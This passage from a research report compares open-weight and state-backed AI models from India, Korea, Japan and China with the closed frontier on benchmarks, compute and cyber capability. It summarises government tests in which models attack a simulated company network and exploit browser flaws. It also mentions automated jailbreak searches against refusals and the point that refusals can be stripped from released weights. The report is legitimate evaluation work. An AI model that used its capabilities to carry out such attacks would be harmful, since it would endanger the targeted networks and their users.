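| Sarvam-M | 23.6 billion | All | Built on Mistral Small | – | 8 |
| Sarvam 30B | 32 billion | 2.4 billion | 16 trillion | 2.3 × 10²³ | 12 |
| Sarvam 105B | 106 billion | 10.3 billion | 12 trillion | 7.4 × 10²³ | 18 |

The time lag is measured from the release of the first closed model to reach 18 on the same version of the index, which was probably version 4.0. The November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 17 in Artificial Analysis' results. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 20.4, according to Design for Online's *o1-mini*, a page that republishes the index scores, and Design for Online's *o1-preview* gives that model 23.7. OpenAI released both models on 12 September 2024. Sarvam 105B followed 540 days later, so its lag is at least 17.7 months, and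 it is longer if an earlier closed model also reached 18. The lag of Sarvam 30B is at least as long, since any closed model with 18 points had also passed 12.

Sarvam 105B scored about 39 points below the leading model that spring, which had 57. It was also at least 24 points below the best open model, and it trailed open models of its own size, including Mistral Small 4 at 27 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 33.

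### Why Sarvam's own results look better

Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* reports much more favourable results. In the company's tests, Sarvam 105B beat GLM-4.5-Air, a Z.AI model of the same size, on 13 of 14 benchmarks, but Artificial Analysis put GLM-4.5-Air five points ahead. Comparing the results skill by skill explains much of the disagreement.

| Skill | Test | Sarvam 105B | GLM-4.5-Air | gpt-oss-120b | Tester |
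|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | AIME 2025 | 88.3 | 83.3 | 90.0 | Sarvam |
| Short programming problems | LiveCodeBench v6 | 71.7 | 59.5 | 72.3 | Sarvam |
| Repairing real software | SWE-bench Verified | 45.0 | 57.6 | 50.6 | Sarvam |
| Finding facts on the web | BrowseComp | 49.5 | 21.3 | – | Sarvam |
| Customer service with software tools | τ²-Bench | 68.3 | 53.2 | 65.8 | Sarvam |
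| Difficult command-line tasks | Terminal-Bench Hard | 1.5 | 20.5 | – | Artificial Analysis |

Sarvam 105B is strong at mathematics and at short, self-contained programming problems. This assessment rests partly on AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, which Artificial Analysis dropped in January 2026 along with the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, The Decoder reported. Many models now do well on these tests, so a high score no longer places a model near the frontier.

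Version 4.0 instead included command-line work, research-level physics and AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers (Artificial Analysis lists all ten). Sarvam 105B scored −60 on AA-Omniscience because it often guessed when it should have declined to answer. Sarvam's training may have widened the gap between the two sets of results. In reinforcement learning, the company rewarded the model partly for answers that software could check, and mathematics and short programs are the easiest to check this way.

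The company's tables also contain mistakes. The blog post lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Next at 34.46 percent on SWE-bench Verified, well below Sarvam's 45. The model card, Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B*, lists Qwen3-Next at 60.9 percent, which leaves Sarvam last of the four models compared. Sarvam tested its own model in both cases, so the independent scores are a better basis for estimating the lag.

Agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps with software tools, bear most directly on cyberattacks, and Sarvam 105B's results on them are mixed. Artificial Analysis gave the model 25 points on its agentic index, compared with 21 for GLM-4.5-Air, and also rated it higher on professional office work. But Sarvam 105B did badly on command-line tasks and on understanding other people's code, and breaking into a computer usually requires both.

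Sarvam 30B scored 2.3 percent on Terminal-Bench Hard, slightly higher than the larger model. The published percentages are consistent with 132 attempts per model, which would mean three successes for the smaller model and two for the larger. Both scores are near the bottom of the scale, and the difference is too small to show that either model is better.

### Later models in 2026

In July 2026 Sarvam announced new models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, for customers to adapt (*Sarvam AI Launches Platform for India-Centric AI Models* (2026)). It planned a private preview for August. If the 70-billion model uses all its parameters for each token, it took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP to train, only slightly more than Sarvam 105B took.

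On 22 November Sarvam published Sarvam-105B-1711, an update with the same number of parameters. Sarvam places it among low-cost, light models and does not claim that it is at the frontier. A user on X calculated that it averages 73.9 on eight tests of conversational agents, against 74.0 for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but Kanchwala notes that nobody has audited the figures. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam* shows no score for Sarvam on version 5.0.1, so the update's lag cannot be calculated in the same way. A compressed copy is 65 gigabytes and runs on a single workstation card, so far more people can run it than can run the largest Chinese models.

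Sarvam's most ambitious plan is a model with more than a trillion parameters. Kumar said in July that the company was training it from scratch and expected it within six months, or by the end of January 2027, as Kanchwala reported in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*. He wants it to compete in coding, cybersecurity, simulation and scientific research. If the model becomes competitive in cybersecurity and Sarvam publishes the weights, the weak command-line results of earlier Sarvam models will be a poor guide to the risk from this one.

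### BharatGen

BharatGen has a closer tie to the state than Sarvam does. The government launched it in 2024 and later awarded it ₹988 crore ($112 million) for open-source models in Indian languages (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India’s Big AI Build*). That is ten times Sarvam's subsidy. If BharatGen spent the whole award on chips at the $1.56 an hour estimated above, it could buy about four times the chip-hours that the mission allotted to Sarvam.

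BharatGen has so far spent its money on small models. Param-1 had about 2.9 billion parameters and worked in English and Hindi. In February 2026 BharatGen launched Param2, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion parameters that supports 22 Indian languages. BharatGen publishes its models on Hugging Face with its workflows for further training, according to Business Standard's *BharatGen unveils Param2 17B multilingual MoE model under sovereign AI push* (2026). Param2 is probably no more capable in general than Sarvam 30B, but this is a guess based only on its smaller size.

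Rishi Bal, BharatGen's chief executive, said the project had used roughly 4,000 chips for more than a month (Padmanabhan 2026, *'Most real-world use cases don't need trillion-parameter AI'*). If these were comparable to H100s and ran at 40 percent of their top speed, they could do about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. Param2 can't have needed that much. Bal later put BharatGen's full dataset at more than 20 trillion tokens (Free Press Journal, *'No Single Tariff Can Hit Us'*). Training all 17 billion parameters on all of it would take only 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Param2 uses a fraction of its parameters at a time. Experiments and abandoned runs presumably used much of the rest.

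Bal does not want to chase the frontier. He argues that most businesses and government offices need cheap models that know Indian languages and customs. But he promised progressively larger models during 2026, and IMPRI's *From Proposals to Products* mentions plans for a trillion-parameter "mother model". Kanchwala's *BharatGen Adds Bankers, Generals & A Google Engineer To Advisory Board* reports that in November the Param2 models were still only moving into wider use.

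### The compute needed to catch up

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is a reasonable target for Sarvam 105B because it was among the strongest open models when it came out in January 2026. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly eight times as much as Sarvam 105B. The K2 Team in Abu Dhabi used only about three times Sarvam 105B's compute to bring K2 Horizon within about six points of GLM-5.2, although it trained its model later and could learn from more published work.

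The eightfold figure assumes that Sarvam would get as much capability from each operation as Moonshot does, which may be optimistic. Alibaba's Qwen3 30B A3B, which uses about 3 billion parameters at a time, scored 22 on the index, four points above Sarvam 105B. Epoch's compute estimate for the much larger Qwen3-235B implies about 36 trillion training tokens. If Alibaba trained the smaller model on the same number, the training took about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly less than for Sarvam's model. This calculation leaves out Sarvam's reinforcement learning and any bigger models Alibaba may have used to teach Qwen3 30B A3B.

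The model to catch up with is now Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. If it uses 3 to 5 percent of them at a time and Moonshot trained it on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, its training took 1.0 to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 14 to 34 times the compute of Sarvam 105B. Both the percentage and the token count are guesses.

India may be able to manage even that. Running at 40 percent of their top speed, 4,096 H100s could complete the main training of Sarvam 105B in just over five days and match the training compute of Kimi K2.5 in six weeks. Matching Kimi K3 would take an estimated ten weeks to almost the full six months of Sarvam's award. A team training its first large models will use its chips less efficiently, and it needs many of them for experiments and generating training text. Still, if Sarvam received everything the mission allotted, a shortage of chips explains only part of its distance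 from the open frontier. Data and experience probably explain much of the rest.

Sarvam's trillion-parameter model could reach early-2026 levels of training compute. If it activates 52 billion parameters per token, like Mistral Large 4, and trains on 20 trillion tokens, it will take about 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Moonshot used roughly that much to train Kimi K2.5 a year earlier.

### Tests of hazardous capability

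Sarvam trained its models to refuse harmful requests, including some specific to India, and used automated attacks to find prompts that bypassed the refusals. Neither its release post nor its model card reports a test of whether the models could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Any results from India's AI safety institute would be better evidence than a refusal rate, provided it tested the models with their refusals removed.

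Without such tests, distance from the danger thresholds has to be judged from other evidence. For cyber, that evidence is fairly reassuring, because a model that fails about 98 percent of difficult command-line tasks is very unlikely to reach OpenAI's High level.

The evidence on biology is weaker. Sarvam 105B scored 15 points below gpt-oss-120b on the Artificial Analysis index, and gpt-oss-120b has a lower ECI than Claude Opus 4, the rough mark for the biological threshold. But Sarvam reports 78.7 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 75.4 for Claude Sonnet 4, so the model's knowledge of science may be stronger than its general score suggests. However, judging by AA-Omniscience, it would give a novice many confident wrong answers, and the novice would struggle to spot them.

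## South Korea and Japan

South Korea's government runs a competition to develop the country's best AI models and supplies the contestants with chips. The strongest entry in the first round, LG's K-EXAONE, trailed closed models by about a year. In August 2026 a model from the start-up Motif Technologies trailed by roughly five months, but the judges eliminated Motif, and the three remaining teams scored much lower. Japan has also publicly funded several models, some trained from scratch and others built from American or Chinese weights.

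### What the Korean state paid for

The Ministry of Science and ICT launched the competition with five teams in June 2025 and plans to choose two finalists in February 2027. It supplies chips and helps pay for data and staff. Lee reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026) that the ministry provided about 768 Nvidia B200 chips in the first half of 2026 and promised about 1,000 for the second. Each team gets 1,000, which cost about 40 billion won ($30 million) to rent, according to Money Today's *Second round of the extended match... Concerns over falling behind global models* (2026).

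If the earlier figure was also per team, and the chips ran at 40 percent of their top speed, each team could do about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in six months, nearly twice what Epoch AI estimates Moonshot needed to train Kimi K2.5. As in India, a shortage of chips alone probably doesn't explain why most Korean models trail the open frontier.

The rules require teams to train their models from scratch, and in January 2026 the ministry dropped Naver Cloud, an early favourite, for not doing so. The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project* reports that Naver had fine-tuned existing overseas models. KBS World's *Chính phủ Hàn Quốc công bố ba nhóm tiếp tục phát triển* describes a narrower fault, saying that Naver had directly used part of an Alibaba model. The ministry also eliminated NC AI, and Motif later took the vacant place.

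### K-EXAONE's lag

On 31 December 2025, LG AI Research released K-EXAONE, a mixture-of-experts model that has 236 billion parameters and uses 23 billion at a time. The Korea Times (2026) reported that it scored 32 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, ranking seventh among open-weight models worldwide. It was the only model in the top ten from outside China, which had six, and the United States, which had three.

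K-EXAONE scored 19 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the best closed model, and 10 below Z.AI's GLM-4.7, the best open one, on version 4.0 of the index. By spring the gap to the leading model had grown to 25 points.

The first closed model to reach 32 almost certainly came out after OpenAI's o1-preview (September 2024), which scored well below that, and very probably no later than o3 (April 2025). K-EXAONE therefore lagged by about 8.5 to 15.6 months.

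Comparing K-EXAONE with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b helps narrow this range. K-EXAONE scored one point lower. The first closed model with a higher ECI than gpt-oss-120b was o1, in December 2024. If the two indexes rank these models similarly, K-EXAONE was about a year behind closed models.

LG probably used much less computing power than the leading Chinese laboratories. Digital Today reported that NC AI trained its entry, VAETKI, on 10 trillion tokens. If LG used the same number of tokens, K-EXAONE took about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly twice as much as Sarvam 105B and a quarter as much as Kimi K2.5.

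### The models of August 2026

All four teams in the second stage published their weights by 31 July 2026. The sizes and licences below come from *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교* (서, 2026), and the index scores come from *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026). The last two columns compare each model with the leader, a Claude Opus model that scored 63 points.

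| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Licence | Index score | Score gap | Share of leader's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif 3 | 314 billion | 13 billion | Non-commercial without permission | 47 | 16 | 75% |
| Upstage's Solar Open2 | 250 billion | 15 billion | Commercial use, with "Solar" in the name of derived models | 37 | 26 | 59% |
| SK Telecom's A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | Apache 2.0 | 35 | 28 | 56% |
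| LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 | 750 billion | 37 billion | Apache 2.0 | 31 | 32 | 49% |

Motif's size and licence are those of the beta version it published in July.

The models rank in exactly the reverse order of their active parameter counts. LG and SK Telecom had chosen to make their models much bigger, but the extra parameters have not helped so far. SK Telecom's first entry, A.X K1, had 519 billion parameters, and LG's first entry had less than a third as many parameters as its K-EXAONE 2.0. *'독파모' 4강 승부처는 '효율'…모델별 전략 뜯어보니* (정, 2026) reports that LG took a short cut by reusing its earlier model's weights to build the larger one. Lim Woo-hyung, co-head of LG AI Research, conceded that the improvement might look modest but called the larger size a necessary step towards competing with frontier models (안 and 서 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*).

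Motif 3 was much closer to the frontier. It scored about the same as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released on 19 February, and below GPT-5.4, released on 5 March. The lag is about five months, counting from either release to the end of July, but it would be longer if an earlier closed model had also reached a score of 47. The ministry ranked Motif 3 tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China.

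The judges eliminated Motif anyway. Benchmarks counted for 40 of the 100 points, expert reviews for 35 and user evaluations for 25. Only 4 points separated the best and worst teams on benchmarks, compared with 5 on user evaluations, where Motif did poorly. Motif objected that it had the highest benchmark score and still came last overall. The ministry wanted models that people would use, so reaching the final is weak evidence of capability.

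Losing Motif also explains why the ministry seemed to contradict itself. In August Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that the gap to the world's top models had narrowed since the first stage. In October he said it had widened since Anthropic's Mythos appeared in April, as reported in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*. K-EXAONE had 63 percent of the leader's score in January. Motif 3 raised the best Korean result to 75 percent in August, but Upstage, the best team still in the competition, had only 59 percent. The index changed version between January and August, so these percentages show the trend only roughly.

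### The 95 percent target

The competition's official goal is a model with about 95 percent of the performance of leading global models. In August the ministry applied this goal to the Artificial Analysis index and said a Korean model would have needed more than 57 points. That implies a reference score of about 60, slightly below the scores of the three leading models Money Today lists (61, 62 and 63). Using the top score instead would raise the target to almost 60 points.

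The formal evaluation used other tests. Its first-stage benchmark section had three parts, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). A public agency's tests of mathematics, reasoning, long texts, reliability and safety were worth 10 points, and 13 widely used international tests were worth 20. The third part used benchmarks tied to specific targets, and LG and Upstage both got full marks on it. Outside the official scoring, LG compared K-EXAONE with gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, according to Digital Today. Both are open models from 2025 that were behind the frontier, so matching or beating them would not show that a model met the target.

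A relative target measures a model's score as a share of the best score available that day, which differs from its time lag even when the test and reference model are fixed. When the frontier advances slowly, a model with an old level of capability can still have a high share. In April 2024, Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B had 94.8 percent of the best model's ECI but was 13 months behind. Motif 3 had 75 percent on a different index but was only about five months behind.

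The share also depends on where a scale starts. The ECI's zero point is arbitrary, yet subtracting 100 from every score would cut Mixtral's share from 95 percent to 76. The share is high for almost every model on tests where most good models score near the maximum. Sarvam 105B's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics exam, was 98 percent of gpt-oss-120b's, although the model was 15 points behind on the Artificial Analysis index.

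A target score also encourages teams to train for the test. In 서 (2026), *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*, An Gwang-seop of Sejong University warns that reusing old benchmarks encourages this and recommends a wider range of tests. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University would use an outside index, such as Artificial Analysis', only as a pass mark or for 20 to 30 percent of the total score. Otherwise, he argues, the state ends up spending its budget to climb a foreign leaderboard.

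The government has since lowered its ambitions for this competition. Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon now wants its models to come closer to the open-weight models in use worldwide (The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026)). A separate programme, planned for March 2027, is meant to compete with the leading Chinese open models. Its proposed budget of 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) includes 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won for training data, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026). That is ten times as many chips as one team has now, and companies would have to match the public investment.

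### Results published by December 2026

LG announced K-EXAONE 2.5 on 9 November after eight weeks of further training and offered developers free access through an API. Its score on Automation Bench, a test of office automation, rose from 16.9 to 74.6, close to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 74.9. 이 (2026) reports in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중* that GLM-5.3 beat LG's model on three of four agent tests. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software development, LG's model scored 59.2 percent and GLM-5.3 scored 64.0.

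LG ran these tests itself, and V4.1 Flash is one of DeepSeek's lighter models. Such a large jump on one benchmark could also come from training on similar tasks. Still, the result suggests that K-EXAONE 2.0 had been poorly trained for agent work, and that LG could fix some of this quickly without a new base model. Sports Chosun's *Koo Kwang-mo stresses focus and prioritization in pursuit of a “technology supergap”* (2026) reports that LG aims to finish a "frontier-level" model by January 2027.

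Independent scores from December are much lower. On 2 December Artificial Analysis listed Upstage's Solar Pro 4 at 14, A.X K2 at 9 and K-EXAONE at 8 on version 5.0.2 of its index, while Claude Fable 5.2 led with 66. ITHome's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分* gives these scores, relaying a report by the Korean outlet The Elec. A.X K2 fell from 56 percent of the leader's score to 14 percent in less than four months. The leader had improved a little, but most of the fall must come from the harder index, since A.X K2 had not changed. Motif 3 was missing from the list. Mistral Large 4 scored 26 on version 5.0, so the remaining Korean teams are probably behind Mistral too.

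Just as these scores appeared, Bae claimed a much better result, saying that a free public AI service due to start on 15 December had reached 90 percent of the performance of paid foreign services (ABC Color's *Corea del Sur anuncia que pondrá en marcha el 15 de diciembre* (2026)). SK Telecom, Kakao and KT are building the service, and the rules let them use foreign models for up to 20 percent of the work. A well-designed service can also outperform its underlying model by using search or connections to government systems. The 90 percent figure could therefore be accurate for some everyday tasks, but it can't be used to estimate a lag without the tests or the names of the foreign services.

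### Japan

Two of Japan's best-known publicly supported models were trained from scratch in late 2024. LLM-jp, a research consortium led by the National Institute of Informatics, released a model with 172 billion parameters that December. A subsidiary of Preferred Networks, a Tokyo company, made PLaMo-100B with subsidised computing time. LLM-jp trained its model on about 2.1 trillion tokens, which implies roughly 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. PLaMo-100B was trained on about 2 trillion tokens, which implies roughly 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. LLM-jp's model came out a year before K-EXAONE but is estimated to have used more compute.

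LLM-jp claimed that its model beat GPT-3.5 on Japanese-language tests. If GPT-4 was the first closed model to score higher, the lag was about 21 months. Japanese tests probably favor a Japanese model, so its general lag may have been longer. The model is not a mixture of experts, so its training took far more compute per token than K-EXAONE's. Both developers have since released newer models, which these estimates do not cover.

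Other Japanese projects start from foreign weights. The Institute of Science Tokyo and AIST, a national research institute, built much of their Swallow series by training Meta's Llama further on Japanese text. NEDO's *独自映像データを活用した防犯ドメイン特化VLM基盤モデルの研究開発* describes how NEDO, a public agency that funds industrial research, is funding the company Asilla to train Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 27 billion parameters to recognise incidents in security-camera footage. Asilla has eight million recordings of unusual events and plans to sell the result to shopping centres and office buildings.

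Japan's early from-scratch models compare well with Korea's on training compute but lagged further behind the frontier. Openness varies within both countries. LLM-jp published its training data as well as its weights. Preferred Networks restricted PLaMo-100B to non-commercial use, much as Motif did with its beta, while LG and SK Telecom now use Apache 2.0.

### Tests of hazardous capability

The Korean evaluation included safety, and the ministry praised LG's model, K-EXAONE, for reliability and risk management. Digital Today reported that LG's in-house ethics committee also checked the model. Such checks, like refusal rates, don't measure how much a model could help an attacker. South Korea and Japan each have an AI safety institute that could measure that.

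General scores are less reassuring here than for most Indian models. K-EXAONE scores about the same as gpt-oss-120b, which is within the margin of error of the rough mark for the biological threshold, so K-EXAONE could be on either side of that mark. Motif 3 scores about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which puts it close to the rough mark for OpenAI's High level in cyber. The ministry also judged that Motif came close to the world's leading companies on difficult agent and coding tests (안 (2026), in *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)*). Those skills are useful in cyberattacks, so Motif 3 is the Korean model that most needs a proper cyber evaluation.

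The next one may come from a project the ministry started in August to develop a model specialised in cybersecurity. Two consortia bid for it, SK Telecom with Upstage and Naver Cloud with LG, according to Money Today's *'Let's Create a K-Mythos'… Security-Focused Foundation Model Battle Between SKT and Naver* (2026). Specialised training could bring the winner's model to OpenAI's High level for cyber even if its general score stays as low as A.X K2's. The ministry would need to know whether the model had reached that level before anyone published the weights.

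## China: the open models closest to the frontier

The most capable open-weight models come from four Chinese companies: Z.ai, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. In mid-2026 the best of these models were about four to seven months behind closed models at carrying out cyberattacks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Two months later Z.ai announced a model with much stronger cyber skills, and held back its weights for two weeks because of them.

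### Ties to the state

Z.ai has the closest ties to the state of the four companies, though none of them is a government body like the Abu Dhabi institute that makes Falcon. Researchers from Tsinghua, a public university in Beijing, founded it as Zhipu AI in 2019, and investment funds owned by cities including Hangzhou and Zhuhai put money into it in 2025. It also has plenty of private capital. According to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. By mid-July its market value was $65 billion, although its 2025 revenue was only $105 million.

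The other three have weaker ties. DeepSeek grew out of a privately owned hedge fund, High-Flyer. Alibaba is a listed company best known for online shopping, and Moonshot is a private start-up with Alibaba among its investors.

Z.ai's models are state-backed if money from a city government is enough to qualify. The argument for counting DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba is that officials encourage open releases and Beijing can stop them, a power the proposed export licences would strengthen. Neither is material support, so on the known facts these three companies' models are state-backed only in the loose sense that Mistral's are. Evidence that the companies had trained them on subsidised public computing power would change that.

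### AISI's tests of July 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the cyber skills of AI models since 2023. In July 2026 it published its first public comparison of open and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open model when released.

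One part of the comparison uses 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, such as cryptography or finding flaws in software. Eighteen suit people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit people with one to three years' experience, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

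GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier, at all four difficulty levels. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. AISI also ran its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, and the two open models were still closest to the same closed models.

The other part measures whether a model can carry out a whole attack by itself. AISI built a simulated company network of about 20 machines, called The Last Ones. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

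GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, which is just under seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the frontier of cyber capability, so V4 Pro is at least seven months behind the frontier on this test.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also can't tell why a model stalls. GLM-5.2 may have lacked the skill for a particular step or lost track of a long plan. Losing track of long plans would hold models back for less time, because developers are working hard to improve performance on long tasks for commercial reasons.

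The lag had narrowed since 2025, when AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September. However, the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all date from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had recorded. AISI warns that its July result does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

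The open models were also cheaper to use. At the developers' list prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4 Pro cost $0.28. The lower prices let an attacker make up for some unreliability by trying again. These costs are estimates because AISI ran the open models on other companies' servers.

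AISI thinks its method slightly underestimates the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. But the simulated network leads to overestimates, because it is easier to attack than a real company's. It has no human defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms.

### The American assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 in the same month. It downloaded the weights, ran them on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark results, so poor hosting probably didn't distort its findings. CAISI rated the model equal to Opus 4.6 in cyber capability, as AISI did on the short tasks, and equal to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, in general capability. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in cyber capability and six months in general capability.

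CAISI's results on individual tests show how much the distance depends on the skill. All the scores below are percentages.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (exploiting known browser flaws) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (difficult security puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
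| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

GLM-5.2 scored close to the closed models on public tests, both in science and on SWE-bench Verified. On PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, its score was little more than half of GPT-5.5's. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability was between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Others have also found longer lags on private benchmarks, though part of the difference here may be because PortBench is harder.

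CAISI also tested how readily GLM-5.2 helps with dangerous requests. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks. It never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which required it to build an exploit but gave no criminal purpose.

In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI graded the answers for compliance and detail but not for accuracy, so the result isn't evidence either way on whether the model could help a novice make a weapon. GLM-5.2's score on GPQA Diamond is slightly more concerning, because it suggests the model knows about as much graduate-level science as Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released with extra protections against biological misuse.

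CAISI did all its testing with Z.ai's trained refusals in place. Anyone with the weights can remove those refusals, so CAISI's safeguard results are a lower limit on how much help a determined user could get.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Britain's AISI and America's CAISI tested the model together in the meantime and released the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July.

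Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and gives credit for each stage on the way to a complete exploit. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 did not reach that stage in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models reached it in 20 on average.

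On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. With only ten runs, Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to over 40 percent.

Still, one complete run proves that the model can complete the attack. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody directs it to and gives it initial access. Even closed models had only recently gained this ability. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that no public model had yet completed a simulated attack on a company from start to finish, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. If the centre used the same network, an open model completed the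 attack within four months of the first closed one.

The institutes call their assessment preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, so their overall estimate of Kimi K3's cyber capability is based only on ExploitBench and has a wide margin of error.

Kimi K3's cyber results are weak for a model with such strong general scores. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained it on the answers of Anthropic's Claude models (distillation). Anthropic blocks advanced requests about cyberattacks, so training on Claude's answers would add little of that skill. Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, but that model had been out for only about five weeks when Moonshot launched Kimi K3. A simpler explanation is that Moonshot had not trained Kimi K3 much on exploiting software. Such training can work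 quickly, as Z.ai's next model showed.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), states that both use the same base model and that all the gains come from later training. Z.ai reports these cyber results:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
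| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym (exploits built in up to six hours, out of 869 tasks) | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym is within the margin of error, which is about two points either way on 1,507 tasks. Finding a flaw is only the start of an attack, and GLM-5.3 remained well behind the closed models on both tests of exploiting flaws.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise cyber tasks. Z.ai describes the cyber capability as "emergent" and writes that it "developed faster than we expected", which makes it sound accidental. Presumably the company expected an improvement but underestimated its size.

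The speed of the change matters for every open-weight model because a cyber test on release day gives only a lower limit on what people can later train the model to do. GLM-5.2's weights were public all summer, so any group with enough skill and computing power could have tried similar training.

Outside testers confirmed that GLM-5.3 had improved. CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model in an assessment dated 17 September, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which also reports Anthropic's own tests. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in those tests GLM-5.3 built complete ExploitBench exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference is well within chance. On a private Anthropic test of 100 harder tasks, GLM-5.3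 succeeded in four, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded in none.

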